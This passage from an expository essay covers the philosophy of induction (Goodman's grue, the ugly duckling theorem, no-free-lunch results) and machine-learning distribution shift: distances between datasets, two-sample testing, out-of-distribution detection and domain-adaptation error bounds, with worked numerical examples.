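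Goodman's own answer was that we should prefer rules whose terms people have often used in actual predictions, such as "green". He called these terms entrenched. This describes our practice well but is a weak justification for it. Every successful prediction that an emerald would be green could also have been a successful prediction that it would be grue. The two terms differ only in how often people have used them, and it is hard to see why the colour of a stone should depend on that.

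Warren's *Gruesome Counterfactuals* discusses one of the most popular alternatives, which is that an observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue. Critics reply that a speaker of the other language could claim the reverse, and Warren argues that this reply fails. Even if Warren is right, the answer relies on knowing what would happen to emeralds in other circumstances, and a list of observed colours does not contain that information.

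### Why every pair has equally much in common

Goodman (1972) attacked the notion of similarity itself in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. If two things are similar when they share many properties, we need to know which properties to count. If we count all of them, any two things share as many properties as any other two, so every pair is equally similar.

Suppose three photographs show a cow on grass, a cow on sand and a camel on sand. Each photograph either has a given property or lacks it. If two properties count as the same when exactly the same photographs have them, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different properties, one for each possible set of photographs.

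| Photographs with the property | Example of such a property |
|---|---|
| None | Shows a horse |
| 1 | Shows grass |
| 2 | Shows a cow on sand |
| 3 | Shows a camel |
| 1 and 2 | Shows a cow |
| 2 and 3 | Shows sand |
| 1 and 3 | Shows an animal on its usual ground |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Shows an animal |

Any two photographs appear together in exactly two rows, the row for that pair alone and the row for all three. So each pair shares two properties, and the cow on sand is no more like the other cow than like the camel. The same proof works for n objects. A set that contains a given pair may include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

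Satosi Watanabe named this result the ugly duckling theorem, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Counting only simple properties doesn't avoid this conclusion, because which properties look simple depends on which ones we start with. If we start with "cow" and "sand", then "on its usual ground" looks contrived, since it means that exactly one of them applies. But we could start with "cow" and "on its usual ground" instead, and then "sand" would be the contrived property, defined in the same way from those two. "Green" and "grue" are interchangeable in the same way, and Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) proves a general theorem that covers both cases.

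Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, points out that the absurd conclusion needs two premises besides the theorem: that every possible description corresponds to a property, and that resemblance depends only on how many properties things share. Blumson rejects the second premise and weights each property by how natural or important it is. If "cow" has a weight of 3, "sand" 1 and "on its usual ground" 0, the cow on sand is more like the other cow than like the camel. If we swap the weights of "cow" and "sand", it is more like the camel.

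Goodman had considered such weights and objected that a property's importance changes whenever the context or people's interests change. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight and a passenger by destination. This is a serious objection to using one fixed notion of similarity for all purposes, but it matters much less to someone who, like the pilot, knows which property to compare.

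### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a result that resembles the ugly duckling theorem. It is about learners, which are methods that take labeled examples and return a rule for labeling new ones. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it, every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is 50% when averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels.

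Suppose three patients are each ill or healthy, and all eight possible sets of diagnoses are equally likely. Two learners see the first two diagnoses and predict the third. One predicts that it will be the same as the second, and the other predicts the opposite. If the first two patients are ill, the third may be ill or healthy, and each learner is right in one of those two cases. The same is true for the other three combinations they might see, so each learner is right in four cases out of eight. A large neural network would also be right in four, because it too has to choose between two equally likely answers.

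The theorem also applies to testing the learners on held-out patients and keeping the better one, because that procedure is itself a learner. This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees that a test score is probably close to the true risk, but not that the risk is low.

To do better than chance, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is anything that makes it prefer some rules to others that fit the training data equally well. A common piece of advice is to prefer simple rules, but *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which this is harder to apply than it looks. An unknown function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. It returns 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and the task is to predict what it returns for 0.

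f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

If we keep only the remainder after division by 19, both functions fit all three observations, because the product in f₂ is zero at 4, 8 and 11. But f₁(0) = 0 and f₂(0) = 9. According to learning theory, we should prefer a small hypothesis class, since a good fit in a small class is less likely to be luck. The straight lines ax + b form a class of 19 × 19 = 361 functions, which includes f₁. But f₂ belongs to a class of the same size, the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b. To most of us, this second class looks chosen to fit the data, and it was, but we can't tell that from its size. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the more general point that the guarantees for methods that penalise complex models are relative to an ordering of models that the developer supplies, and that this ordering determines which models count as simple.

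Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, experience with earlier problems cannot tell us which bias to use. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, the solutions to the first hundred contain no information about the next one. Their proof restates Hume's circle as a counting argument.

### Are real problems spread evenly?

The obvious reply is that real problems are not drawn at random from all possible ones. Goldblum and colleagues support this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. Random data almost never have a program much shorter than the data themselves. Fewer than one in a million random strings of bits can be shortened by 21 bits or more. But when they used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image collections and tables, the labels shrank far below the size that random labels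 would need. This is overwhelming evidence that the labels were not drawn from the even distribution in Wolpert's theorem.

Goldblum and colleagues also found that one bias can work in very different fields. They rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images, then trained networks designed for photographs on them. The tables have no spatial structure, but the networks learned them well enough for the researchers to prove meaningful limits on their error. Even untrained language models, with random weights, assigned higher probability to simpler continuations of number sequences.

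A related no-free-lunch theorem concerns how many examples a learner needs in the worst case, which is when the data are spread evenly over all inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that the original theorem no longer applies once we know that the distribution is far from even. The paper then proves a weaker version that does apply, so uneven data reduce the problem but don't remove it.

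I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but it does not produce a neutral measure of simplicity.

How short a description is depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any preference among possible data can be presented as a preference for short descriptions in some language. They suggest favouring rules that are easy to reach from the information one already has. An ideal learner that does this can do worse than another predictor only to the extent that the other predictor already contains information about the data. No computer can run the ideal learner, so it serves as a standard of comparison.

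*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also raises the question of whether the world is simple or datasets look simple because of how people collect and classify the data. If datasets look simple for the second reason, a bias that works on one hospital's records may work less well where staff record things differently.

Preferring simple rules also does little to prevent shortcuts. "Cows stand on grass" is probably simpler than any description of a cow's shape.

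### How a learning method makes the choice

Some methods use an explicit distance. Suppose a nearest-neighbour model has to make a prediction for a patient aged 50 with a systolic blood pressure of 150. Patient A is 52 and has a pressure of 130, while patient B is 60 and has a pressure of 148. With age in years, the squared distances are

A: 2² + 20² = 404

B: 10² + 2² = 104

so the model copies B's label. With age in months, they are 24² + 20² = 976 and 120² + 2² = 14,404, and the model copies A's. The patients are the same, but the change of unit has given age 144 times as much weight. Other methods use a kernel, a function that assigns a similarity score to each pair of inputs, and they let similar training examples count for more in a prediction. The kernel's formula then contains the choice of weights.

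Developers can also build in an invariance, a change to the input that must not affect the answer. Turning a photograph of a galaxy by 180 degrees leaves the galaxy's class the same: a spiral is still a spiral. If f(x) is a model's score for an image x, and Rx is the image after a half-turn, the developer can use the average

s(x) = ½ [f(x) + f(Rx)].

Two half-turns restore the original image, so s(Rx) = s(x). The new model gives the same output for a galaxy and its half-turned copy, however many pixels differ, without having to learn this from examples.

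The same formula would cause errors in a model that reads digits, because a half-turn changes a 6 into a 9. If every 9 were an exact upside-down 6 and all ten digits were equally common, the model would have to give 6s and 9s the same answer. It would then misread at least half of them, or at least 10% of all digits.

Suppose a technician installs the camera upside down. Galaxies lie at all angles in the sky, so the distribution of galaxy images stays the same. For the digits, an image that used to mean 6 now means 9, which is concept shift. Even for galaxies, the right invariance depends on the task. Mirroring an image doesn't matter for telling spirals from other galaxies, but it reverses the answer if the task is to say which way the spiral arms wind.

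Neural networks leave more of the choice of similarity measure to training. They turn each input into a list of numbers, its features, and base the prediction on these. Training tends to give inputs with the same label similar features, so distances between features depend on the training data and can reflect shortcuts learned from them. A network that has learned to recognise hospitals may place X-rays from different hospitals far apart even if the patients' lungs look the same. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a long move from hand-made image features to networks with a few built-in invariances, and then to methods with even less built-in structure. The newer methods still have an inductive bias, since without one they could not do better than chance.

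Similarity depends on the task, but a measure can still be wrong for a given task. Goodman imagines a glass of water, a glass of hydrochloric acid, and a glass of water coloured red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two liquids are both colourless, but a measure that groups them together is wrong for a thirsty person. Developers can test a measure by checking whether labeled examples that it places close together usually have the same label. But this test uses data from P, so a measure that passes may still fail under Q, as it would for the digits after someone turned the camera.

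## How is the distance between two datasets measured?

Statisticians have defined many distances between distributions, and two of them can disagree about which of two datasets is closer to a third. Suppose a clinic's baby scale always reads 0 kilograms when empty, and let P be the distribution of its empty readings. A second scale always reads 0.01 kilograms when empty (Q₁). A third reads 0 kilograms nine times out of ten and 10 kilograms otherwise (Q₂). Whether Q₁ or Q₂ is closer to P depends on the distance used.

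### Five measures

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set A of outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets A

The total variation between P and Q₁ is 1, the highest possible value, because the reading 0.01 has probability 0 under P and 1 under Q₁. Between P and Q₂ it is only 0.1. Total variation depends on how much probability has moved, not on how far. The distance from P to Q₁ would still be 1 if the second scale read 0.000001, and the distance from P to Q₂ would still be 0.1 if the third scale sometimes read 1,000.

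The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

KL divergence is not symmetric. When the prevalence of a disease falls from 10% (P) to 1% (Q), KL(Q‖P) is 0.071 and KL(P‖Q) is 0.144. The divergence is infinite if the first distribution can produce anything that the second cannot. KL(Q₁‖P) and KL(Q₂‖P) are both infinite for this reason, so they can't be used to rank the scales. In the other direction, KL(P‖Q₁) is infinite and KL(P‖Q₂) is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105.

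If two distributions are pictured as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. Turning P into Q₁ means moving all the sand by 0.01, so the distance is 0.01. Turning P into Q₂ means moving a tenth of the sand by 10, so the distance is 1. This reverses the ranking given by total variation, which puts Q₂ ten times closer to P than Q₁ is. By Wasserstein distance, Q₂ is a hundred times farther away than Q₁. Like the distances in a nearest-neighbour model, the Wasserstein distance depends on units. In grams, the two values are 10 and 1,000.

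The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, which assigns a similarity to each pair of inputs:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E is the average. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. A common kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2τ²), where the bandwidth τ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. With a bandwidth of 1 kilogram, the MMD is 0.01 for Q₁ and 0.14 for Q₂, the same order as the Wasserstein distance gives. With a bandwidth of 1 gram, readings of 0 and 0.01 kilograms no longer count as similar, and the MMD becomes 1.41 for Q₁ and 0.14 for Q₂, the same order as total variation gives.

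The fifth measure is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell which dataset an example comes from. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact relation to total variation. If half the examples come from each distribution and a is the accuracy of the best possible classifier, then TV = 2(a − ½). Any actual classifier has at most this accuracy, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on TV. A classifier given the scales' readings rounded to a tenth of a kilogram could not tell Q₁ from P.

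| Distance from P | Q₁ (always 0.01) | Q₂ (10 in one reading out of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.1 |
| KL(P‖Q) | infinite | 0.105 |
| Wasserstein | 0.01 | 1 |
| MMD, bandwidth 1 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| MMD, bandwidth 0.001 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Best classifier's accuracy | 100% | 55% |

Both rankings can be right. If the clinic's software rejects any scale that doesn't read exactly 0 when empty, it will reject the second scale every time and the third only one time in ten. If the harm is proportional to the error in kilograms, the third scale causes a hundred times as much harm on average as the second.

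### What a distance guarantees about the loss

Total variation, Wasserstein distance and MMD have a common form. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, write it as the largest difference in average value over a set F of test functions:

d(P, Q) = max |E_P f(x) − E_Q f(x)|, over all f in F

If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the result is total variation. (Sriperumbudur and colleagues allow values from −1 to 1, which doubles it.) If F contains every function whose slope is at most 1, the result is the Wasserstein distance. For MMD, F is the kernel's unit ball, which contains smooth functions of limited size built by adding up copies of the kernel.

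This explains the reversal. A test function that completely separates P from Q₁ has to rise from 0 to 1 between the readings 0 and 0.01. Its slope is then 100, but the Wasserstein distance only allows slopes up to 1. For Q₂, the best function within that limit is f(x) = x, which reaches 10 and is too large for total variation.

The form is useful because a model's loss can serve as the test function. Let ℓ(x) be the average loss of a model h on inputs equal to x. Under pure covariate shift ℓ stays the same, so the change in risk, R_Q(h) − R_P(h), is just the difference between the averages of ℓ under Q and under P. Each distance then limits the change for one kind of loss:

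loss between 0 and B: change ≤ B × TV

loss with slope at most L: change ≤ L × Wasserstein distance

loss with kernel norm at most Λ: change ≤ Λ × MMD

The KL divergence gives a limit indirectly, because total variation is at most √(KL/2), a result known as Pinsker's inequality.

In the earlier example, a screening test errs on 5% of young people and 20% of old people, and the share of young people falls from 80% to 20%. The total variation distance between the two populations is 0.6, so the error rate can rise by at most 60 percentage points. It actually rises by 9. If we know that the error rate always lies between 5% and 20%, we can use that range of 0.15 instead of 1, and the limit becomes 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, or 9 points, which equals the actual rise. Both calculations use the same distance between the populations, but the second gives a tighter limit because it uses more knowledge about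 the model.

Limits of this kind are often loose, and sometimes nobody can compute them. The straight line that approximated y = x² on the interval from 0 to 1 had a mean squared error of 0.0056 there and 1.34 on the interval from 1 to 2. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of inputs is 1, and the slope of the squared error reaches 13 at x = 2, so the mean squared error can rise by at most 13. This limit is about ten times the actual rise, and a developer could calculate it only by already knowing the true curve beyond x = 1. The Wasserstein distance gives no such limit for a classifier's error rate, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 where the predicted label changes and so has no finite slope there.

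No distance between inputs alone can put an upper limit on the error that concept shift causes. If cats and dogs swap labels, as in the earlier example, the photographs stay the same, and so do all five measures. Comparing pairs of inputs and labels would reveal the change, but that requires labels from the target data.

These limits also cover the worst case in a large set of functions, most of which are not the loss of any model a developer would consider. A smaller set based on the hypothesis class gives a tighter limit.

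### Estimating a distance from samples

Analysts have only samples of P and Q, and some measures are much harder to estimate from samples than others. If a scale reports many decimals, two samples from the same distribution will share no readings, so the total variation between the samples is 1 although the true value is 0. Sriperumbudur and colleagues cite a proof that for every method of estimating a distribution from samples, there is some distribution for which the estimate is off by more than 0.25 in total variation, however large the sample. Analysts can group readings into bins first, but the result then depends on the bins. For example, P and Q₁ may be identical after readings are grouped into bins a tenth of a kilogram wide. Estimates of the KL divergence converge, but sometimes arbitrarily slowly.

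Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that the error in estimating the Wasserstein distance from samples shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/d), where m is the sample size and d is the number of measurements per example, which must be above 2. With ten measurements, halving this bound on the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. For MMD, the error shrinks like 1/√m regardless of the number of measurements, so halving it takes four times as much data.

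That advantage is smaller than it looks, because the MMD itself can shrink as measurements are added. Sriperumbudur and colleagues work out an example with two bell-shaped distributions whose means differ by 1 in every measurement. By their formula, with the bandwidth fixed at 1, the MMD is 0.29 for one measurement and 0.0004 for twenty, although twenty measurements make the two groups much easier to tell apart. An MMD of 0.01 can therefore be large for one pair of datasets and small for another.

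Computing time also differs: according to Zhang, Zhang and Song (2026) in *Cross-Fusion Distance*, it grows roughly with the cube of the sample size for an exact Wasserstein distance and with its square for MMD. With ten times as many examples, the Wasserstein distance thus takes over a thousand times as long to compute, and MMD a hundred times as long.

A classifier is probably the easiest of the five to interpret. Analysts train it on part of the pooled data to predict which dataset each example came from, then test it on the rest. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error for its test accuracy. If it performs no better than chance, though, the datasets may be alike or the classifier may be bad.

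### Different, or different enough to matter?

Analysts use a two-sample test to judge how surprising the data would be if P and Q were identical. They often use a permutation test, in which they pool the two samples, shuffle the labels "P" and "Q" many times, and recompute the distance after each shuffle. If the actual distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, they call the difference statistically significant.

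With enough data, any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose the best possible classifier can tell two datasets apart with 50.5% accuracy, so the total variation is 0.01. On 10,000 test examples, the sampling error of the accuracy is about half a percentage point, as large as the classifier's advantage over chance, so the difference is hard to detect. On a million examples, the sampling error is a twentieth of a point, and the advantage is ten times as large. The distance is the same in both cases. Under covariate shift, a total variation of 0.01 can change an error rate by at most one percentage point, which many users would not care about.

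Lu and colleagues report a similar case in artificial data. Two datasets differed only in a small region, and a classifier told them apart with 53.1% accuracy. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares cumulative curves, gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁶, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if P and Q were identical. The classifier told another pair apart with 64.9% accuracy, but the classifier, MMD and Wasserstein tests gave the same p-values for both pairs (0.012, 0.016 and 0.016). A p-value is a poor measure of distance because it depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data.

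A small distance can also matter a great deal. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained a program to control the traffic lights at a simulated intersection in Utah. They measured shift by the largest change in the share of traffic making any one of eight movements, such as a left turn. Despite the paper's title, this formula compares shares, not cumulative curves. They report that a distance of only 0.02 could lengthen travel times by about 50%, so the acceptable distance has to be decided for each task.

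Closeness testing uses the hypothesis that the distance between two datasets' distributions is at most a tolerance ε, rather than that the distributions are identical. Researchers had mostly used the method on data with a short list of possible values. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) extended it to images and other complex data in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* They suggest setting ε from a reference pair of datasets. For example, if a model trained on one photograph collection is known to work acceptably on a second, the distance between those two collections becomes the tolerance for a third.

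The permutation test no longer works here. It relies on the fact that shuffling labels changes nothing if P and Q are identical, but now they may differ even when the hypothesis is true. Zhou and colleagues instead derive how much the estimated distance varies from sample to sample. Their test reports a distance above ε if the estimate exceeds

ε + 1.645 × σ / √m,

where σ measures that variation and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm.

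Their distance is also a modified MMD. They found that pairs of distributions with the same MMD can differ in how easy they are to distinguish with a sample of 50, so they divide MMD² by a quantity that is smaller when both distributions are tightly concentrated. Across five datasets, with a tolerance of 0.5, the test caught 95.1% of excessive distances on average, a modest gain over the 92.4% caught with ordinary MMD.

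Zhou and colleagues advise reading a negative result as "within tolerance". I think this is too generous when the sample is small. If ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, a test with 100 examples from each dataset raises an alarm only when the estimate exceeds 0.18, so a true distance of 0.15 will usually pass. With 10,000 examples the threshold is 0.108, and the test will almost certainly flag the same distance. A hospital that wants evidence of safety should instead start from the hypothesis that the distance exceeds ε. With too little data, it would then be unable to conclude that the distance is within tolerance.

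### Pixels or features?

Raw pixel values are a poor basis for comparing images. For example, a picture might consist of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1). If the camera moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes by 1. A plain mid-grey picture differs from the original by only 0.5 per pixel, so by this measure it is closer to the original than the shifted stripes are.

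Researchers therefore usually pass both datasets through a trained network and compare the resulting features. Zhou and colleagues did this for variants of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with samples of only 150 images. Lu and colleagues did it for recordings of test drives, which vary in length and in the number of other vehicles, so the raw data can't be lined up.

A network can discard the information that has changed between two datasets, and no distance computed from its features can recover it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so it gave the two similar features. A standard distance in feature space separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537,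 where 0.5 is guessing. Lu and colleagues state that their own method requires features that keep whatever information affects the result the user cares about.

Using features also brings back the problem of units. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying all features by two doubles the Wasserstein distance, although the overlap between the groups is unchanged, and that a few extreme points can raise it sharply. Their alternative compares the spread within the two groups with the spread of the pooled data, so scale cancels out. But it is zero whenever the groups have the same centre, even if every reading in one group is 0 and the other group is split evenly between −10 and 10.

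### Judging a single input

These measures compare whole datasets, but a hospital might instead want a warning about one unusual patient. A dataset can shift even when no single patient is unusual. If the share of old people at the clinic rises from 20% to 80%, every patient is still of a familiar kind, so only a comparison of groups can show the shift.

The natural method for single inputs is to fit a generative model, which assigns a probability density to every possible input, and flag inputs with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this with the model Glow in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and scored photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means higher density.

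| Images scored by the model trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |

The model assigned a much higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kind of image it was trained on. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits, or a factor of 2³³⁰⁰ in density. The same reversal occurred with two other types of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets, including handwritten digits scored by a model trained on clothing images. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUC below 10% for detecting house numbers by likelihood, which is far worse than guessing.

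Part of the explanation applies even to a perfect model. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and each input is a record of 100 tosses. A record of 100 heads has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular record with 90 heads is 9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion times less likely. Records with 90 heads are common only because there are about 17 trillion of them. If someone substitutes a coin with two heads, every record it produces will score higher than an ordinary one. Kim and Yoon use a general formula for this, where p is the model and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is:

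E_P log p(x) − E_Q log p(x) = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

For the coins, this is 15.2 − 0 + 0 − 46.9 = −31.7 bits. The two-headed coin differs from the first, which adds 15.2, but it is also much more predictable, which subtracts 46.9. House numbers are likewise simpler than photographs of animals. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that density correlates strongly with how much a standard image format can compress the picture.

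One proposed fix is to flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. This would catch the two-headed coin, but it would miss a record of 90 heads followed by 10 tails, which has exactly the usual probability even though anyone would find it odd.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more basic objection: density depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. If an invertible function f turns a single number x into f(x), the new density is

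p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Suppose a machine cuts square tiles whose sides are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. Every tile has density 1 when described by its side length. When described by its area, a tile with side x has density 1/(2x), which is 5 for a side of 0.1 and 1/2 for a side of 1. The larger tile now has a tenth of the smaller tile's density and so looks more unusual, although the tiles and the machine are the same. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any densities. With two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

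They also construct an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. The black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger than the white pixels' range, so both groups have the same density. A density test would flag only a few dark grey pixels, whereas a viewer would call the white pixels the anomalies.

Pixels are arguably not an arbitrary choice of coordinates, since people designed cameras and image formats to suit human eyes. That may be a good reason to use them, but it is prior knowledge about the task, which Le Lan and Dinh want researchers to state openly.

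Density ratios do not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. Total variation and the KL divergence are unaffected for the same reason, but the Wasserstein distance and MMD can change. Using a ratio to score single inputs, however, requires specifying how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width around 2. Scoring inputs by their true density under the first curve gives an AUC of 0.86. A grossly wrong model, centred far to the left of both curves, gives 0.92, the best possible, because it scores larger numbers as more unfamiliar. It works better only because the unfamiliar inputs in this example tend to be larger, and it would do much worse than guessing if they lay around −2.

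Detecting unfamiliar single inputs remains unreliable in 2026, at least for images. Many detectors use a classifier's uncertainty instead of a density. Li and colleagues tested such detectors on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. One reason is that a classifier's uncertainty can be high for an ordinary photograph that shows two objects. Larger models trained on more data do better, but they improve slowly on hard cases. With the largest network they tested, even a linear classifier trained on labeled examples of the unfamiliar images fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUC on the hardest comparison.

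Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers improves detection of most new classes. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it also lowered accuracy by over ten points on familiar objects photographed or drawn in a new way. For a hospital that wants its model to work with a new scanner, that loss of accuracy could outweigh the benefit of better detection.

Work on densities has continued. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five earlier fixes, all of which reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. Its own method tests batches of inputs using many more of the model's internal values. The reversal may be largely a problem with images, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) seeks to explain why it is rare in tabular data.

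To fix this, Kim and Yoon add random noise to each input before scoring it, with more noise for inputs that are less similar to the training images. Noise makes an input less predictable and so lowers its density. The method restored the expected order on ten pairs of image collections. But it worked about as well when they gave the model only the noise, without the image, so the density model was contributing little. The similarity scores that set the amount of noise came from the features of another network, trained beforehand on a large photograph collection.

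## How does the relevant distance depend on the model and the loss?

If a screening rule uses only a blood value, its error rate stays the same when the laboratory buys a new machine that gives the same readings. But every record now carries a new machine number, so total variation puts the old and new records as far apart as possible. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) replaced total variation with a distance that counts only differences that can affect the models in the hypothesis class. They used this distance and one other quantity, which depends on the labels, to bound how much worse a model can do on new data.

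### From all differences to relevant ones

They start from a bound that uses the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation and so runs from 0 to 2. Let f_P(x) and f_Q(x) be the correct labels, 0 or 1, for an input x under the source and the target. For every model h,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + L1(P, Q) + min( E_P|f_P(x) − f_Q(x)|, E_Q|f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| ).

The last term is the share of inputs whose correct label has changed, measured under whichever distribution makes it smaller. Ben-David and colleagues expect this share to be small in practice. They find two problems with the L1 term, which also apply to total variation. Samples do not give a reliable estimate of it, and it is a maximum over all possible sets of inputs, including sets unrelated to the mistakes of any model in the class.

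The two machines illustrate the latter fault. Let x₁ be the blood value, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let x₂ be 0 for the old machine and 1 for the new one. The source is uniform on [0, 1] × {0} and the target on [0, 1] × {1}. The set "x₂ = 1" has probability 0 under the source and 1 under the target, so the L1 distance is 2, its maximum, and the bound allows a target error of more than 200%. But suppose each model in the class flags a patient when x₁ exceeds some cut-off t, and the patients with x₁ above 0.5 are ill, whichever machine measured them. Every model then has the same error on the source and the target.

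The H-divergence, where H stands for the hypothesis class, looks only at sets of inputs that some model in the class would flag:

d_H(P, Q) = 2 · max |P(h(x) = 1) − Q(h(x) = 1)|, over all h in H

A cut-off of t flags a fraction 1 − t of the patients in each dataset, so the H-divergence between the two machines is 0.

To limit errors, though, we need to know how often a model is wrong, and that depends on labels that nobody has for the target. Ben-David and colleagues get around this by comparing the model with other models. Two models h and h′ disagree on the set of inputs where h(x) ≠ h′(x). For the cut-offs 0.3 and 0.6, this set contains the patients with blood values between 0.3 and 0.6. The divergence over disagreements is

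d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 · max |P(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − Q(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|, over all h and h′ in H.

The HΔH-divergence can be larger than the H-divergence. If blood values were uniform on [0, 1] in the source and on [0.25, 0.75] in the target, the shares of source and target patients flagged by any single cut-off would differ by at most 0.25, so d_H would be 0.5. But the cut-offs 0.25 and 0.75 would give different predictions for half of the source patients and all of the target patients, so d_HΔH would be 1. For the two machines, both divergences are 0.

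The remaining ingredient is λ, the combined error of the best single model for both datasets:

λ = min [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)], over all h in H

If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both the source and the target, so there is little point in training on the source to predict the target.

### The bound, line by line

Let h* be the model whose combined error is λ. If a model h is wrong about an input, then either h* is wrong about it too, or h and h* disagree on it. Hence

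R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*).

The last term is the rate of disagreement under the target. We can replace it with the rate under the source if we add the difference between the two:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + P(h ≠ h*) + |Q(h ≠ h*) − P(h ≠ h*)|.

Both h and h* belong to the class, so by definition the difference is at most half of d_HΔH:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + P(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q).

When h and h* disagree on an input with two possible labels, one of them is wrong, so P(h ≠ h*) is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). The errors of h* on the two datasets add up to λ, which gives the main result:

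R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

The proof never assumes covariate shift. The labels may change in any way, and λ covers the cost.

Suppose that the correct cut-off for illness is 0.7 on the new machine but still 0.5 on the old one, with patients above it ill. The inputs haven't changed, so the divergence is still 0. For any cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, the error rates on the two machines add up to 0.2. No other cut-off has a lower total, so λ = 0.2. A model trained on data from the old machine learns the cut-off 0.5 and makes no errors there. The bound on its target error is therefore 0 + 0 + 0.2, which equals its actual error. If the new machine reverses the labels, as in the example of the cats and dogs, every model's two error rates add up to 1. Then λ is 1, and the bound correctly allows for a complete failure.

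A richer class of models could also use the machine number. The linear rule x₁ − 0.2x₂ > 0.5 has a cut-off of 0.5 on the old machine and 0.7 on the new one, so λ falls to 0. But the class now contains a rule that flags everyone measured on the new machine and nobody measured on the old one. This rule and one that flags nobody disagree on all target patients and no source patients, so half the divergence is 1.

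| Inputs the models use | Patients who are ill on the new machine | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood value | Above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood value | Above 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
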